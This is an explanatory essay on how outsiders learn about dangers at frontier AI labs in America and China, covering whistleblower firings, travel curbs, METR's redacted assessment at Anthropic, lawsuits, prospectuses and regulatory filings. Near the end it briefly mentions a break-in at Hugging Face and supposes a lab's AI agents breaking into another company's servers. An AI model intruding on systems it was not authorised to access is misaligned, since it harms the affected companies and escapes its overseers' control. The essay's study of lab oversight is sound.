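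On October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

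The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. Outsiders would need to see the messages to judge, and so far they have only statements from named people on both sides. But the dispute did become public. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, even though its owner, News Corp, had signed a deal in 2024 to sell articles to OpenAI. The researchers then gave their version under their own names.

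American law may protect such employees less than one would expect. Federal whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, such as securities fraud, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, narrows this gap by forbidding frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety. However, it protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. METR is none of these, so the act might not cover a researcher who disclosed too much to METR.

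Labs can also discourage employees from speaking after they leave. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the story came out.

### Travel limits on Chinese staff

*DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (Osawa and Liu, The Information, March 2025) cites three people familiar with the company who said its executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Two others said that officials in Zhejiang province were screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that staff had to surrender their passports, and that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities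 had imposed the travel limits.

By May 2026 the state was more clearly involved. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that government agencies now required some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling overseas (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). A fuller copy of the story, ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), says officials chose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, not only their rank or employer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to requests for comment.

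In September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese outlet relaying the report, notes that the rule was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of all restricted employees.

All these accounts of travel limits rest on anonymous sources, and most of the later coverage repeats Bloomberg, so the number of articles adds little evidence. Published rules make the accounts more believable. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes Chinese rules, in force since July 1, 2026, that restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders. Newtalk reports that since September 15, officials can also stop citizens from leaving China for breaking export-control rules in ways that could endanger the country's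 technological security.

The travel limits are reportedly meant to keep technology and talent in China. They could also silence whistleblowers, though none of the sources describes an attempt to do so. An engineer who can't attend a conference abroad loses one of the safer opportunities to talk to a foreign researcher or reporter, and one whose family needs permission to travel has more to lose by angering officials.

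Nobody at a Chinese frontier lab seems to have gone public with a warning about a model's safety. The closest case concerns honesty about where models came from. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported statistical similarities between the weights of one of Huawei's Pangu models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A writer who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged on the code-sharing site GitHub that colleagues had passed off other companies' models as their own. Huawei's lab denied that it had built the model by further training someone else's. Readers couldn't check whether the writer worked at Huawei because the post was anonymous.

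The lack of a known safety whistleblower could mean that Chinese labs have had little to report, that they employ few people to look for problems, or that those people are afraid to speak. An employee may also have warned the government without the public hearing of it. Chinese law lets people report dangers to the authorities, but broad laws on state secrets and espionage make it risky to tell foreigners.

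### Reporters in China and America

Foreign news organisations have few reporters in China and can't easily add more. Chinese citizens may work for them only as news assistants, not as reporters. In 2020 China expelled American journalists working for the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, after the United States limited the number of Chinese citizens who could work there for Chinese state media. Much of what the world reads about DeepSeek therefore comes from unnamed people speaking to reporters who may be outside China.

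Chinese journalists are much closer to the labs, but censors can order their editors to delete an article. Business and technology outlets have more freedom than political ones, and they have learned a good deal about the labs. Liang Wenfeng gave two long interviews to Waves, published by the business outlet 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024. In the second, he said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. He also estimated that Chinese labs might need four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs, training methods and use of data were less efficient.

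Liang made this estimate five months before V3 came out, when he had no famous training-cost figure to defend, and it was unflattering to his own industry. Both facts make it more credible than a similar statement after January 2025 would be. Still, an interview shows only what the founder chose to tell a friendly reporter. Chinese newspapers have since published anonymous reports about DeepSeek's chip plans and fundraising, but an investigation of its censorship work or its dealings with the security services would be far harder to publish.

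American reporters can publish without official approval, and employees who talk to them risk being fired and perhaps sued, but rarely jailed. This helps explain why much more is publicly known about disputes inside OpenAI than inside DeepSeek, so the difference in coverage is poor evidence that OpenAI has more disputes.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a lab can see far more than most reporters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the most thorough example. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, 2026. They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR says it took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

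METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

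Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in ability and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration was visible in the models that Anthropic used internally, so people outside the company could hardly have established it, and publishing the weights of released models wouldn't have helped.

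METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so the public still can't check it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the public evidence was all the evidence METR had.

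METR's earlier reviews are good evidence that it doesn't simply endorse what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) said Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR also found Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of other evidence.

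Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had a public and a private version. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

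That mattered because Anthropic has a threshold for early warning of this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR and also named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as partners. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. This removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators who want to be invited back still have a reason to soften their criticism.

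A lab can also turn a tester away. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). On December 3 a British minister told Parliament in a written answer that the country's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister didn't mention Anthropic's refusal, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the institute tests every leading model before release.

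No outside evaluator has published an assessment of a Chinese frontier lab based on access like METR's. The closest case is Zhipu, which let selected security companies examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. They could test the model, but nothing suggests they saw Zhipu's internal research data. Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have also assessed the risks of Chinese models. Their work helps show what those models can do, but it does not show whether DeepSeek's research is speeding up as Anthropic's is, or what DeepSeek's unreleased models can do.

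### What lawsuits have exposed

In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. A lawsuit by book authors against Anthropic exposed part of the company's training data, and in a June 2025 ruling Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public its founders' private emails and sworn testimony about the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023.

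Court records are strong evidence because lying under oath is a crime and the other side can challenge what a witness says. But they come out slowly and cover only what somebody has reason to sue over. Anthropic, for example, began downloading pirated books in 2021, four years before Alsup's ruling. Judges also seal commercially sensitive documents, and a settlement usually ends the search for more evidence.

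Chinese courts don't give litigants broad powers to demand documents, and they publish only some of their judgments. A lawsuit can still confirm that something went wrong. In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had sabotaged ByteDance's training work. ByteDance confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, but said the rumours greatly exaggerated the damage. It later sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Outsiders learned of a failure inside a leading Chinese lab, but most of the detail came from ByteDance, which had a reputation to protect.

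### What companies tell investors

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To do so, they had to publish audited accounts in a prospectus, and Hong Kong law makes directors liable for misleading statements in one. The two prospectuses give these figures for research and development:

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Part of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (million yuan) | 84 | 529 | 2,195 | 1,595 (six months) |
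| MiniMax (million dollars) | 11 | 70 | 189 | 180 (nine months) |

Zhipu spent roughly $305 million on research and development in 2024 (at about 7.2 yuan to the dollar), and MiniMax spent $189 million. Those totals are about 55 and 34 times the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run that year. They include salaries, failed experiments and work on several models, most of which DeepSeek left out of its figure. They don't show what DeepSeek spent, but they make it very hard to believe that a competitive Chinese lab could cover a year's research with a few million dollars.

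DeepSeek has published no prospectus, so it has disclosed less about its costs than two of its smaller rivals, even though its costs attract more curiosity than those of any other Chinese lab. Prospectuses also contain little about most of the other disputes, because investors want to know about revenue, legal risks and access to chips. A company can describe its computing suppliers in general terms without listing every data centre.

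Anthropic is preparing to sell shares in the United States. In an amended S-1, the document a company files before such a sale, it said on November 10, 2026 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's assessment, published five days earlier, may have prompted the statement, but the timing doesn't prove it. Anthropic has a strong reason to be accurate because securities law lets investors sue over a false statement in an S-1.

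### What labs must file with governments

Chinese providers have to give their regulator more information before launch than American labs must give any US agency. To register a public chatbot, a company submits its safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords, the questions it used to test the model and its rules for labelling training data. If these documents were public, outsiders could settle many arguments about censorship, for example by reading the keyword list instead of trying to infer it from thousands of prompts. But the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes little beyond the names of the service and its provider, the place and date of registration and a file number.

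| Rules | What the government can get | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| China's chatbot registration | Safety assessment, blocked keywords, test questions, labelling rules | Basic registration details |
| California's frontier AI act | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from models used internally | Large developers' safety frameworks; a report on each new frontier model; anonymised summaries of incidents |
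| EU's AI Act | Technical documents; for the most powerful models, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | A summary of the training data |

California's act also keeps much of what it collects private, because it exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's public records law. Reporters can't obtain them with an ordinary request. The act's main advantage over the Chinese system is that large developers must publish their safety frameworks and follow them, which gives outsiders a standard to judge them by.

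The California and EU laws apply their strictest duties only to models trained with a great deal of computing. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the 9.7 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. V4-Pro's pre-training falls 3% short of that, but post-training counts too, and DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how much computing it used there.

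The EU excuses developers of free, open-weight models from most of the documentation it requires, unless the model poses a systemic risk. If V4-Pro's post-training took even 4% as much computing as its pre-training, the total would exceed the systemic-risk threshold, and DeepSeek would have to notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. Enforcing those duties might be difficult. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in 2025, the company replied that EU data protection law didn't apply to it.

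### What the state knows and the public doesn't

Chinese officials may already be investigating one of the accusations that outsiders can't settle. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), Gizmodo reported in September that the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude. The regulator could demand server logs from both companies and question their engineers, and would then probably know within weeks whether Anthropic's accusation was true. But it might have reason to keep the answer quiet, because confirming the accusation would embarrass two leading Chinese labs and support the American case against them.

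American officials withhold information too. Congress heard classified evidence about Chinese labs' chips and distillation, but the public got only a short statement. Commerce Department officials also left CAISI's early tests of R1 unpublished for months.

In both China and the United States, a government may learn of an accident long before the public does. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Chinese rule covers cybersecurity and might not apply to a model that only behaved dangerously in a test. But if a lab's AI agents broke into another company's servers, the Chinese government might well learn of it sooner than California's would.

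### Would the public learn of a danger sooner in America?

The case for the American system is that more people can hold a lab to account. An employee can go to a reporter, a victim can sue, and a prosecutor or a congressional committee can demand documents, each without the others' permission. In China, the same few authorities supervise the labs, the press and the courts, so one decision to keep a danger quiet could block several of these routes at once.

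The events of 2026 support this only in part. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, though it may have had little choice because Hugging Face could have disclosed it first. A foreign victim of a Chinese lab's agents could also go public. The acceleration at Anthropic became public because the company invited METR in. The press exposed the dispute at OpenAI over the firings, and no court was involved in any of these disclosures.

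Public disclosure was not always quick. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had crossed the early-warning threshold, but the public didn't learn this until November 5, 16 weeks later. In the meantime, Anthropic published a risk report whose wording made the acceleration sound less advanced than the company privately estimated.

American labs also withhold their most capable models for a time. In late November a British member of Parliament asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The pause gives the company time to add safeguards, but until it ends, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic and its chosen evaluators to learn what the model can do. When a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, outsiders can start looking for dangers the same day, which is how Epoch AI discovered GLM-5.3's skill at writing Firefox exploits.

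An outsider would therefore probably learn of a dangerous ability sooner in a released Chinese model than in a secret American one. But an outsider would probably learn sooner of a training accident, or of a dangerous model used only internally, if the lab were American. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many people who have already shown that they will speak up, whereas the Chinese public would have to rely on a leak like the one at ByteDance.

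Elected politicians are also testing how much information they can get. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4, though White (2026), speaking for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). His committee would struggle to compel an American company, but the US Congress could issue a subpoena. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested this, and Mowshowitz has since urged Congress to do it.
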